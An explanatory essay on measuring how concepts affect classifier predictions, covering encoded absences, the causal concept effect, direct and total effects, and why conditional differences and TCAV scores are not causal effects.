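What counts as the absence of a concept can change the size of its measured effect. Suppose a classifier gives a bar a score of 0.5, plus 0.3 if it is red and minus 0.2 if it is green, while grey makes no difference. A red bar scores 0.8. Repainting it green lowers the score to 0.3, an effect of 0.5. Repainting it grey lowers the score to 0.5, an effect of 0.3. Erasing the network's signal for red also gives an effect of 0.3, provided that the network stores red and green separately. Now suppose we compare the red bars in a dataset with all the others, of which 90% are green and the rest are grey. The others average 0.32, so the difference is 0.48. All of these figures are correct, so "the effect of red" is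 incomplete unless we say what red is being compared with.

Night, which Goyal and colleagues list as "night time" among their concepts, is a harder case because removing it from a photo means adding daylight, or at least dusk, and daylight brings shadows and stronger colours. If an analyst's list has both "night" and "day", she can't set "night" to absent and leave "day" as it was, because the result would be a street with no lighting conditions. Goyal and colleagues say that their definition assumes one can change a single concept and leave the others alone, and that this may fail when concepts exclude one another. Treating day and night as two values of one concept, "time of day", solves this problem, but the effect is then defined for a pair of values and not for "night" by itself. Erasure gives a state between the two, but possibly one that no photo would produce, and the network's output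 for such a state may be poor evidence of how it treats real photos.

### When a network responds to what is missing

In all four cases the analyst decides what absence is. A network can also learn to use the absence of something as evidence. Hesse and colleagues call this an encoded absence, and they define it by comparing two versions of an input x that differ only in whether they contain the concept:

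activation(x with the concept) < activation(x without the concept)

If this holds, the unit encodes the absence of the concept in the context of that input. The same definition works for a class score or a direction in activation space.

The mechanism requires a negative weight from whatever detects the concept, and a positive input that keeps the unit active when the concept is missing. The positive input can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or a constant. In an example from Hesse and colleagues, a network can recognise an Irish setter, a breed of dog, partly from its snout and feet and partly from the absence of another breed's snout, such as the Sussex spaniel's.

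Suppose a unit computes 1.0 times "setter fur" minus 0.8 times "spaniel snout", where each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A photo with setter fur and no spaniel snout gives 1.0. Adding the snout lowers this to 0.2, so the unit encodes the snout's absence, but only when the fur is present. A photo of an empty beach has no spaniel snout either, yet the unit gives 0 because there is no fur to supply the positive input. Adding a snout to the beach lowers the sum to −0.8, which many networks turn back into 0 before passing it on, so the rest of the network receives the same value either way.

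Ordinary explanation methods tend to miss this. Integrated Gradients, starting from a baseline of zero, gives each input of this unit its weight times its value. For the setter photo, the fur gets 1.0 and the snout gets −0.8 × 0 = 0, so the whole attribution goes to the fur. Photos of setters rarely contain spaniel snouts, so a saliency map usually has none to mark. Many maps also show only the size of each contribution, which would hide the minus sign even if a snout were present. Feature visualisation, which searches for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, would find plenty of setter fur and no snouts.

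Methods that cut their concepts out of photos of the class also miss this effect, because photos of setters contain no spaniel parts. TCAV could in principle find it, since the unit's slope with respect to the snout is −0.8 even when the snout is missing. But someone would first have to think of testing spaniel snouts.

Hesse and colleagues propose two remedies, both small changes to existing tools. The first, non-target attribution, computes the attribution map for one class on photos of other classes. When the map for "Irish setter" is computed on a photo of a spaniel, the snout gets a negative value. The second remedy finds the inputs that activate a unit *least*, measured before the network turns negative values into zero. For the setter unit, these would be spaniel snouts. Hesse and colleagues intend the old and new versions to be used together, since neither alone shows the role of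 both the fur and the snout.

They tried the remedies on a tiny network trained to detect whether an image of scattered coloured dots included a green one. The output for "no green" was positive without a green dot and negative with one. Ordinary maps for this output highlighted the other dots, which supplied its positive input. The non-target map and the least activating patch both showed the green dot. Dots of other colours lowered the output for "green", although they carried no information about the answer. A network can therefore encode an absence that doesn't help with its task.

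### Encoded absences in ImageNet classifiers

To look for encoded absences in realistic networks, Hesse and colleagues used three well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. For each unit near the end of a network, they took the 100 photos that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. The table gives the average activation after pasting different kinds of patch (the scale differs between networks):

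| Network | No patch | Least activating patch | Random patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches lowered the activations much more than random patches did in VGG19 and ResNet-50, and somewhat more in ViT-B/16. The difference was statistically significant for all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most units encode absences.

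However, I would expect nearly any unit with some negative weights to pass this test if enough photos were searched for patches that lower its activation. The formal definition also counts any family of patterns as a concept, whether or not it means anything to people. The experiment shows that the patches keep their effect when pasted into other photos, but not that each unit tracks the absence of something we could name.

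They also looked at what the patches depict, and found units whose activation rises for parts of one class and falls for parts of a similar class. One unit responds to Border Collies, and patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed, lower its activation. This fits the idea that absences help to separate similar classes. The evidence is weak because they present only three examples and, for each, picked three of the eight least activating patches by hand. The full sets of eight were more mixed.

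Hesse and colleagues tested whether these absences affect predictions. For each photo that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important unit and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch of a Leonberger can also change the prediction by activating units that raise the score for "Leonberger", which would be an ordinary effect of presence. When they allowed only decreases in activation, the figures were 8.2% and 3.5%. This second comparison is a better estimate of the effect of suppression alone, which is far smaller than the first comparison suggests. It may still be an underestimate, since they chose the patches using only one unit per photo.

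### Merely missing, or used by the model

A photo of an Irish setter contains neither a spaniel snout nor a teapot. If adding a teapot leaves the "Irish setter" score unchanged, the teapot's absence didn't affect the prediction. If adding a spaniel snout lowers the score more than adding an irrelevant patch of the same size, the model was using the snout's absence. A list of what a class's photos lack therefore doesn't show which absences matter. To find out, we have to add the missing concept, or find photos that contain it, and measure how the score changes.

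The word "not" in an explanation may refer to either case. Mu and Andreas describe units with logical formulas such as "(water or river) and not blue". They mark the positions where a unit is most active (the top 0.5% of its values) and search for the formula whose labelled pixels overlap most with these positions. They measure overlap as the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

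Suppose a unit is highly active on 40 pixels, all of them greenish water, and the label "water or river" covers 100 pixels, including those 40. The overlap is 40/100, or 0.4. If 50 of the 100 pixels are blue, adding "and not blue" shrinks the label to 50 pixels and doubles the overlap to 0.8. The formula's score rises even if blue has no influence on the unit, which may just respond to greenish water. A later paper, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), considers several ranges of activation instead of only the highest, but it still scores "and not" by overlap.

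Hesse and colleagues tested whether these formulas identify anything that suppresses a unit. For units whose formulas contained a "not", they pasted patches showing the negated concept into images. The average activation in VGG19 was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random ones, and in ResNet-50 it was 0.15 with both. So the "not" in such a formula describes where a unit is inactive. For example, Mu and Andreas found a unit that responds to many kinds of sports field and whose formula ends in "not football field" and "not railing", but this doesn't mean that football fields turn the unit off.

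### Removing a bias that works through absence

Encoded absences matter when someone tries to correct a model. In ISIC, a dataset of skin photos for detecting cancer, photos of benign lesions often include colourful patches, and a network can learn to use the patches as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this link by adding an artificial patch to every benign training photo but not to any malignant ones.

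The usual correction adds a penalty during training whenever the score for the correct class depends on the patch. Here this only discourages the "benign" output from rising in response to a patch, because all the patches are on benign photos. The "malignant" output can still fall when it sees one. Hesse and colleagues therefore penalised both outputs. The table shows average accuracy on new photos:

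| Correction during training | Patches on benign photos, as in training | No patches | Patches on malignant photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

On photos without patches, the full correction scored 0.81, the same as a network trained on photos that never had them. When malignant photos had patches, the network classified only 43% of them correctly, as the last column shows. This is much better than the 17% with the presence-only correction, but a patch still led the network to call most cancers benign. This suggests that the bias remained, although Hesse and colleagues take the matching scores to mean that they successfully removed it.

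With only two classes, "a patch suggests benign" and "no patch suggests malignant" describe the same behaviour, since the prediction depends on which output is higher. The presence-only correction failed because it was based on one output alone. An analyst who measured how adding a patch changes the final probability of "malignant" would have seen it fall, whichever output caused the change.

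## What it means for a concept to cause a prediction

If an analyst adds a coloured patch to one skin photo and the classifier's probability of "malignant" falls, the patch caused the fall for that photo. A global explanation needs one figure for all the photos. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect (CaCE) as the average change in the classifier's score when someone sets a concept to present instead of absent. Later work uses the same name for a different quantity, and the two can differ a lot for the same concept and classifier.

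### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues begin with a handwritten digit. Someone intends to write a 7, the intention causes a movement of the hand, and the movement causes the image. A photo comes about in the same way, only with more causes. Their structural causal model has two equations:

(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε_C)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε_I)

Each variable C equals 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent. C₀ is the concept under test, such as "car", and C₁ to Cₖ are the other concepts, such as "bicycle" and "night". The noise term ε_C represents the circumstances that determine which concepts occur, and the function h turns those circumstances into a combination of concepts. Because h produces all the concepts together, it can make cars and bicycles appear in the same photos. The function g then produces the image I from the concepts and a separate noise term, ε_I, which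 covers everything the concepts don't specify, such as the car's position. The classifier f turns the image into a score.

To intervene on C₀, we let h produce a combination of concepts as usual, overwrite C₀ with the value we want, and only then let g produce the image. The causal concept effect compares two such interventions:

CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

E is the expectation, the average over all the images the equations can produce, weighted by probability. The part after the vertical bar gives the value we impose on C₀. Without the "do", the first term would be the average score of images that happen to contain a car. The expectation has the subscript g because it depends on how the images are produced.

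If the classifier returns a score for each class, the effect is a list with one number per class. With two classes whose probabilities add up to 1, the two numbers have the same size and opposite signs, so one of them is enough.

A concept can affect the score only through the image. If a man's hair goes grey under a hat, the image stays the same, so his grey hair has no effect on his score. The same holds for text. In one *LIBERTy* dataset, a disease causes the symptoms that a patient describes in a forum post. Deleting a symptom from the post may change the disease that a model predicts without changing the patient's illness.

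### From single images to the average

The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) is the change in score for one input. *LIBERTy* defines it by changing the concept from its actual value c to another value c′ while keeping the input's noise values ε the same:

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), noise = ε] − f(x)

Here x is the original input, f(x) is its score, and X is the altered input. If the noise terms cover every random step in making the input, only one altered input is possible, so the expectation is that input's score.

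To get a concept's global effect, we subtract the score without the concept from the score with it for every image in a dataset, and then average the differences. One of the two scores always comes from the original image. Suppose a photo with a car has a "bicycle" score of 0.80, and the version without the car scores 0.78. Removing the car changes the score by −0.02, so the car contributes +0.02. Another photo has no car and scores 0.30, and adding one raises the score to 0.34, a contribution of +0.04. The average contribution over these two photos is 0.03.

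We don't need matched pairs to estimate the average effect. If we generated a million images with cars and a million unrelated images without them, using the same h and g, the difference between the two averages would be almost the same as with matched pairs. Measuring an individual effect does require keeping the noise fixed, since otherwise we would be comparing two different streets. Fixing the noise also lets us estimate the average well with far fewer images.

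### Concepts with more than two values

A concept such as colour can have many values. Goyal and colleagues then define the effect for a pair of values, a and b, as the average score under do(C₀ = a) minus the average score under do(C₀ = b). To get a single number for one base value b, they average over the alternatives:

CaCE(C₀, f, b) = (1/N) Σ E[f(I) | do(C₀ = n)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = b)]

N is the number of possible values. The sum runs over every value n except b, so it has N − 1 terms, but the formula divides by N.

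In the formula as printed, the sum could cover either the average scores for the alternatives alone or the whole difference. If it covers only the alternatives, a concept with no influence gets a nonzero effect. Suppose there are 13 colours, as in one of the paper's experiments, and the average score is 0.65 whatever the colour. The twelve alternatives add up to 7.8. Dividing by 13 gives 0.60, and subtracting 0.65 leaves an effect of −0.05.

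If the sum covers the whole difference, a concept with no influence correctly gets zero, but every other effect is too small. With 13 colours, each effect is 12/13 of its proper size. With two values it is half, so the formula doesn't reduce to the ordinary CaCE. Using it to compare a present-or-absent concept with a 13-colour one would therefore underrate the present-or-absent concept. Dividing by N − 1 solves the problem under both readings, so the N is presumably a slip.

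The formula subtracts the score for the base value b, as the two-valued definition subtracts the score for absence. A positive result therefore means that changing an image away from b tends to raise the score.

### One classifier, different effects

Because CaCE is an average, it depends on the population of images as well as on the classifier. Suppose glasses raise a classifier's score by 0.5 on old faces and have no effect on young ones. The effect of glasses is then 0.05 in a dataset where 10% of the faces are old and 0.40 in one where 80% are old, even though the classifier is the same. A reported effect of 0.05 is therefore incomplete unless we know which faces it was averaged over.

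Goyal and colleagues describe CaCE as an explanation of the predictions for a class, but their definition averages over everything that h and g produce. An analyst who wants to know how cars affect the "bicycle" score among photos of bicycles has to restrict the population to those photos. Goyal and colleagues make this kind of restriction when they estimate the effect, by generating images for a given class.

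The effect also depends on g, the process that makes the images. Goyal and colleagues contrast the natural process behind street photos, which may be very complex, with the much simpler process of pasting a fixed picture of a car into an existing photo. In their experiment with images of bathrooms and showers, they always pasted the same object at the same size and in the same place, so they could calculate its effect exactly, but only for that object, size and place. A bigger object that hid the bathtub might have a completely different effect.

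### When one concept causes another

In the model of Goyal and colleagues, no concept causes another. The function h produces all the concepts together, and the intervention overwrites just one. So if we intervene to make a person in a photo old, their hair keeps its colour, even though in reality age turns hair grey.

Bjøru and colleagues include such causes in their framework, which has three parts. The first is a structural causal model of the concepts, with a graph that shows which concepts cause which. A mapping then produces the image from the concepts and any remaining factors, such as the background. The last part is the classifier. With u for the noise terms, z for the concepts, w for the remaining factors, x for the image and ŷ for the prediction, the causal graph is:

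u → z

z and w → x → ŷ

The interventions change only z, because changing pixels directly would lose the connection with concepts that people can name, and nobody can interpret u or w.

The framework assumes that w is independent of z. Suppose age affects the hairline, but "receding hairline" is not on the list of concepts. The hairline is then part of w, so an intervention that makes a young face old does not change the hairline. The measured effect of age would leave out any effect that age has on the prediction through the hairline.

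Bjøru and colleagues tried the framework on classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In their graph for an age classifier, whether a person is young affects both grey hair and glasses, so intervening to make a young person old makes both more likely. *LIBERTy* treats text in the same way. A change to one concept spreads to the concepts it causes, and a language model then writes the new text. In its graph for job applications, gender affects education and work experience.

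*LIBERTy* calls the resulting quantity CaCE and credits Goyal and colleagues with the definition. The formula is the same, but its value depends on what the intervention changes. Goyal and colleagues equate CaCE with the average treatment effect, a term from medicine and the social sciences that normally includes everything a treatment causes. In their model, no concept causes another, so there are no indirect effects to include. When some concepts do cause others, the direct effect must be distinguished from the total effect. The direct effect is calculated with all the other listed concepts held fixed, while the total effect lets them change in response to the intervention.

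### Direct and total effects

Suppose a classifier scores photos of faces for the class "retired" as follows:

score = 0.2 + 0.3 × old + 0.4 × grey hair

Suppose the concepts "old" and "grey hair" are each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and that being old raises the chance of grey hair from 0.05 to 0.60.

To measure the direct effect, we make each person old without changing their hair. The score rises by 0.30 whether or not the hair is grey, so the direct effect is 0.30.

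We let the hair change as well to calculate the total effect. If everyone were young, the average score would be 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.22. If everyone were old, it would be 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.74. The total effect is 0.74 − 0.22 = 0.52. Of this, 0.30 is the direct effect and the other 0.22 comes from grey hair.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The direct effect measures how strongly the classifier responds to signs of age other than grey hair. A developer who plans to stop the classifier from using hair colour would want to know this, because the 0.30 would remain. The total effect measures how much higher these people would score if they were old, including the effect of any change in their hair. A regulator worried about how the classifier treats old people needs this figure, because their hair also affects their scores.

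The direct effect also depends on which concepts are on the list, as Bjøru and colleagues point out. If "old" is the only concept, all of its influence counts as direct. If the list contains every visible sign of age, none of it does:

| Concepts on the list | Direct effect of "old" | Total effect of "old" |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Old, grey hair | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Old, grey hair, and every other visible sign of age | 0 | 0.52 |

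Bjøru and colleagues conclude that the total effect is the more consistent measure. This is a good argument against reporting a direct effect without saying which concepts were held fixed. But the total effect also has a weakness, because it depends on how concepts affect one another in a particular population.

Bjøru and colleagues' equation for grey hair in CelebA illustrates this. It assigns everyone to one of a few types, such as people who go grey when old, men who go grey when old, and the 77% who never go grey. Adding up the types gives the chance of grey hair. In this equation, ageing raises that chance from 0.4% to 22.6% for men and from 0.1% to 7.5% for women. These rates are presumably low because celebrities dye their hair. If we applied our imaginary "retired" classifier to this population, the direct effect of "old" would still be 0.30, but the total effect would be 0.39 for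 men and 0.33 for women. Bjøru and colleagues suggest rebalancing the equation to get explanations that fit the general population.

How much the choice matters in practice varies. The table shows three cases from their experiments. Each figure is the probability that an intervention changes the classifier's prediction, a measure called the probability of sufficiency:

| Intervention | Change spreads to other concepts | Other concepts stay fixed |
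|---|---|---|
| Make people old whom the age classifier labelled young | 0.972 | 0.966 |
| Add makeup to young women whom another classifier labelled unattractive | 0.410 | 0.353 |
| Make one particular young woman old | 0.121 | 0 |

For age in general, the other visible changes are almost always enough, so it hardly matters whether hair and glasses change too. Makeup has a larger effect when the features it influences can also change, because in their graph it affects whether a person appears to have a pointy nose and arched eyebrows. In the last case, the classifier still labelled a woman in a photo young when they aged only her face, but labelled her old when they also added grey hair or glasses. An analyst who kept everything else fixed would report that age makes no difference to the classifier's prediction for this woman.

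These results show that the two quantities differ, but the exact figures depend on the quality of the altered photos. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that the images with grey hair were comparatively poor, and they checked only by eye whether the image generator kept the concepts separate.

An analyst may switch between the two quantities without noticing, by changing which labels the generator is trained on. Bjøru and colleagues explain that a generator trained to change only the label "young" may learn to add grey hair as it ages a face, because the two go together in the training photos. If it is trained on both labels, training pushes it to separate them. So the analyst may be measuring something close to the total effect with the first generator and something close to the direct effect with the second, even if the requested edit is "make this person old" in both cases.

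### Concepts that cannot change alone

Concepts that exclude one another, such as "day" and "night", can't change one at a time. If we set "day" to 1 in a night scene and leave "night" at 1, no image exists for g to produce, so the expectation in the definition is undefined.

"Day" and "night" can be merged into one concept, "time of day". Drawing a causal arrow between them instead would be a mistake, even though the calculation would work if setting "day" to present also set "night" to absent. Day doesn't *cause* the absence of night in the way that age causes grey hair, because the presence of day and the absence of night are the same fact under two descriptions.

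A young person with grey hair is rare but possible, so we can produce the image and obtain a score. However, the training data may include few such faces, so the classifier's response may be erratic. The direct effect still has a definite value, but part of it may come from how the classifier handles unusual images.

### Whether "male" is a separable property

The definition is harder to apply to the effect of "male" on a "doctor" classifier. Goyal and colleagues describe an ideal edit that swaps a male doctor for a female one in the same clothes. This edit assumes that being male is separate from dressing in a certain way, so that we can change one and keep the other.

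Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject this kind of assumption for social categories. They discuss the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate schools but only 35% of the women. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant, and it disappeared within departments. In the usual causal diagram, sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department. To find the direct effect, a researcher holds the department fixed and changes only the applicant's sex.

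Such a calculation requires modularity, meaning that we can alter one causal link in the diagram without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social category isn't modular. In their view, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society, rather than a separate consequence of a bodily trait. Such patterns *constitute* the category, much as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule. If you remove a hydrogen atom, you have a different substance, not water with one property changed.

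Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also use religion as an analogy. Suppose a diagram has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". If the model is modular, we could make all Catholics attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead, without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or any of its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd. They accept that one can imagine a particular Catholic who never attends Mass, and even present her to a decision-maker. But they object that her case doesn't isolate the effect of being Catholic from the effect of Mass, because each gets its meaning partly from the other.

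In the doctor photos, the objection applies to clothes. If a male doctor wears a tie, the ideal replacement is a woman in a tie. But a tie is usually part of looking like a man, so the edit changes only some of what makes up "male". The measured effect therefore comes from an unusual comparison between men and women who dress like those men.

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue that a category can have causal effects even though we can't separate it from its constituents. Their example is a bird trained to peck at red objects. An object can't be red without being some shade of red, so a single causal diagram containing both "red" and "crimson" would not be modular. We can instead use two diagrams, a detailed one with shades and a simpler one with colours, and a rule that assigns each shade to a colour. Changing the colour from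 red to blue then means changing the shade, for example from crimson to cyan.

They treat race, their main topic, in the same way, as a summary of more detailed attributes such as appearance, ancestry and social position. Race causes an outcome if changing race, by changing these attributes, changes the outcome. They use this definition to interpret an experiment in which researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. On some accounts, a person's name is part of what constitutes their race, so changing the name can count as one way of changing race in the simpler diagram.

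This works only if it makes little difference how we carry out the change. When we change red to blue, the bird must behave the same way whether we change crimson to cyan or scarlet to turquoise. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency. They allow an approximate version, in which nearly all the detailed changes have effects close to their average.

We can test directly whether a concept such as "male" has a single effect on a classifier. Suppose an analyst edits photos of male doctors in three ways. Changing only the faces lowers the average "doctor" score by 0.02, changing the faces and hair lowers it by 0.10, and changing the faces, hair and clothes lowers it by 0.25. These drops differ widely, so "male" has no single effect on this classifier, and the analyst should report which features she changed. If all three edits had lowered the score by about 0.10, she could reasonably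 speak of the effect of "male".

So the objection is less damaging for classifiers than for human institutions. Whatever "male" means, each edited photo has a definite score, and we can compare the scores of any two photos. The only dispute is over what to call the effect. Mossé and colleagues also discuss earlier proposals to replace race as the cause with something easier to isolate, such as other people's perception of race (Greiner and Rubin) or signals of race (Weinberger). They don't think these proposals solve the problem of discrimination by people. For an image classifier, though, "signals of being male" is a fair description of the cause, because the classifier receives only the image.

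Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument still matters when someone uses the effect to judge whether a classifier discriminates. Suppose a "doctor" classifier ignores faces but gives much higher scores to people with ties and short hair. With clothes and hair fixed, the direct effect of "male" is zero. But the classifier would still give most men higher scores than most women, so the zero effect doesn't show that it treats them alike. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that acting on such features is part of what acting on sex is. Mossé and colleagues don't settle which features count, but their approach requires the analyst to state her choice, so others can challenge it.

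### The graph is an assumption

To calculate a total effect, we need to know which concepts cause which, and data alone often can't establish this. In the "retired" example, suppose that 30% of the people are old. Then 21.5% have grey hair, and 84% of those with grey hair are old, compared with 15% of the others. An analyst could describe exactly the same data with an arrow from grey hair to age. It would be absurd to claim that grey hair makes people old, but no frequency in the data contradicts it. The effects, however, would be quite different:

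| Arrow | Total effect of "old" | Total effect of "grey hair" |
|---|---|---|
| Old → grey hair | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Grey hair → old | 0.30 | 0.61 |

If the causal graph wrongly shows grey hair causing age, grey hair appears to matter twice as much as age. The correct direction is obvious here, but it is less clear for many other concepts.

Bjøru and colleagues built their graphs with software that looks for dependence between concepts in the data, then gets the direction of each arrow from an expert, usually a large language model. They also made some choices themselves, such as treating age and gender as independent in CelebA because they considered the correlation between them an accident of which photos were collected. They admit that one of the resulting arrows, from gender to smiling, is debatable, but defend it on the ground that society may treat men and women differently in ways that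 affect how often they smile. If the correlation between gender and smiling is also an accident of the collection, the arrow should be removed, which would change the total effect of gender.

Knowing the correct arrows isn't enough to determine every effect, because different equations can fit the same data. Suppose, in the "retired" example, that everyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old. Then 5% are grey at both ages, 55% go grey with age, and 40% never do. Becoming old raises the score by 0.70 for those who go grey and by 0.30 for everyone else, an average of 0.52. If instead hair colour in youth has no bearing on hair colour in old age, 2% of people would be grey only when young. Becoming old would lower their score by 0.10, but the average effect across everyone would still be 0.52.

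Global explanations can rely on the average effect of an intervention over the whole population. Bjøru and colleagues note that computing this average requires only the graph and the probabilities, while the exact equations matter for individuals and for some subgroups. Where the equations are unknown, the researchers compute the range of answers possible under any equations consistent with the data. For makeup, the range was 0.401 to 0.442, which excludes the 0.353 found by keeping other concepts fixed. For rare cases the range can run from 0 to 1, so two models consistent with the data could give opposite explanations with complete certainty.

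*LIBERTy* avoids the problem by generating its own texts from a graph that its creators chose, so the graph is correct for those texts by construction. They answer the objection that the graph may not match the real world by pointing out that an explanation has to be faithful to the model, whether the model has learned real causes or spurious correlations. This is a sound defence of a benchmark, whose purpose is to find out which explanation methods recover a known effect. It doesn't help a hospital or employer that wants the total effect for its own patients or applicants, because that effect depends on how the concepts affect one another among those people.

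An analyst can estimate the direct effect without knowing the arrows between concepts, which may be the best practical reason to prefer it. The analyst only has to list the concepts to hold fixed and produce images that hold them fixed. But interpreting the result still requires the arrows. In the "retired" example, a direct effect of 0.30 understates the influence of age if age causes grey hair, but is the whole influence if the two merely occur together.

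## Why correlation and sensitivity scores are not causal effects

Measuring a concept's causal effect requires altered images, and good ones are hard to make. Two other scores need only the photos an analyst already has. The conditional difference compares a classifier's average score on photos with and without a concept. The TCAV score depends on how the class score responds to small changes inside the network. Either score can be high for a concept that has no effect on the prediction.

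### The conditional difference

Goyal and colleagues call the conditional difference ConExp, short for conditional expectation, and use it as a baseline that involves no intervention:

ConExp(C, f) = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

The CaCE formula without the "do" compares images that happen to have the concept with images that happen to lack it.

In the example of cars and bicycles, suppose 90 out of 100 photos of bicycles contain a car, and so do 10 out of 100 photos without bicycles. The classifier gives a "bicycle" score of 0.95 to every photo of a bicycle and 0.05 to every other photo, with or without a car.

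| | Bicycle photos | Other photos | Average "bicycle" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a car** | 90 | 10 | (90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.86 |
| **Without a car** | 10 | 90 | (10 × 0.95 + 90 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.14 |

ConExp is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. The causal effect is 0, because adding or removing a car never changes the score. The 0.72 comes entirely from the correlation between cars and bicycles in these photos (0.8), multiplied by the gap between the classifier's two scores (0.90).

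ConExp can even have the wrong sign. Suppose cars partly hide the bicycles, so that a bicycle with a car scores 0.85. Adding a car now lowers the score by 0.10 in photos of bicycles and doesn't change it in other photos. The average effect is −0.05, but ConExp is still +0.63.

In this example, we can easily correct for the confounder by comparing only photos that show bicycles. Those with and without cars both average 0.95, so the difference is 0. Statisticians call this kind of comparison adjustment. It works here because there is only one confounder and we have labelled it, but Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the confounders in natural photos. Comparing photos with identical pixels wouldn't help either, since two such photos can't differ in whether they show a car.

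### How TCAV works

To compute a TCAV score for "striped" and "zebra", Kim and colleagues first choose a layer of the network and record its activations for photos of striped things and for random photos. Each photo becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation. They train a linear classifier to separate the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side.

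They then turn to photos of zebras. For a photo x with activations a, let h(a) be the unbounded "zebra" score that the rest of the network computes from those activations. The photo's sensitivity to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive.

Any two sets of photos produce a vector, even sets unrelated to any concept. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photos. They run a t-test on the resulting scores and reject the concept unless the average differs significantly from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. In one layer, for example, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra" but failed the test.

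The neutral value is therefore 0.5. A score of 0 means that a step towards the concept never raises the class score, which usually indicates that the concept counts strongly against the class.

The test protects against chance effects from the choice of random photos, but not against confounding. If all the example photos of cars show streets, streets will influence all 500 vectors. A significant result also does not mean that the concept matters much. If 500 scores averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the t-statistic would be about 4.5, which is highly significant, even though a step towards the concept would raise the class score in only 52% of the photos on average.

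### How a direction becomes confounded

Suppose a layer has only two activations. One is 1 if the photo shows a bicycle, the other is 1 if it shows a car, and each is otherwise 0. The "bicycle" score depends only on the bicycle activation.

An analyst computes a "car" direction from the 200 photos in the table. The photos with cars average 0.9 on the bicycle activation and 1 on the car activation, and those without cars average 0.1 and 0. She uses the difference between these averages as her direction, which is (0.8, 1), or (0.62, 0.78) after scaling to length 1. A step in this direction increases the bicycle activation as well as the car activation, so it raises the "bicycle" score in every photo. The TCAV score for "car" is therefore 1.0, although cars have no effect on the "bicycle" score.

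A linear classifier could avoid this error by using the direction (0, 1), since the car activation alone separates the two groups perfectly. But if the car activation were noisy, the classifier could separate the groups more accurately by also using the bicycle activation, which would confound its direction too.

### The coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues compared these scores with a known causal effect. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and varied how often each kind was red rather than green. They could repaint any bar without changing its position or width, so they could compute the true effect of colour exactly. The fifth column below, added here for comparison, gives the calculated ConExp of a hypothetical classifier that ignores colour and makes no mistakes, assuming equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars.

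| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | ConExp | ConExp if colour were ignored | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The measured ConExp is always within 0.05 of the value for the imaginary classifier, so we can learn a lot from it about the dataset but hardly anything about the network. In the last row, a network that relied heavily on colour scored 1.00, and one that ignored colour would have scored about 0.98.

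The TCAV column is harder to judge because a TCAV score is the share of images with a positive sensitivity to the concept, while the true effect is a change in the classifier's score. So 0.96 isn't an overestimate of 0.39, although Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overstates the importance of colour. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) makes the neutral value 0 by doubling the distance from 0.5, which turns 0.76 into 0.52 and 0.96 into 0.92, but the result still reflects only the sign of each image's sensitivity, not its size. In the last three rows colour did affect the network, and the TCAV scores correctly indicate that nearly all the images responded in the same direction.

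Only the first row could show that TCAV is wrong, and it isn't conclusive because the true effect of 0.00 is rounded to two decimal places. If 76% of the images had a slope of 0.001, the TCAV score would be 0.76 and the true effect would still round to zero. The table also doesn't include a significance test for this score.

In another case from the same paper, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network learned to ignore colour, and repainting a bar didn't change its prediction. Its TCAV score for colour was still 1.0, the same as for the network with a true effect of 0.58, so an analyst couldn't have told from TCAV which of the two networks had a colour bias.

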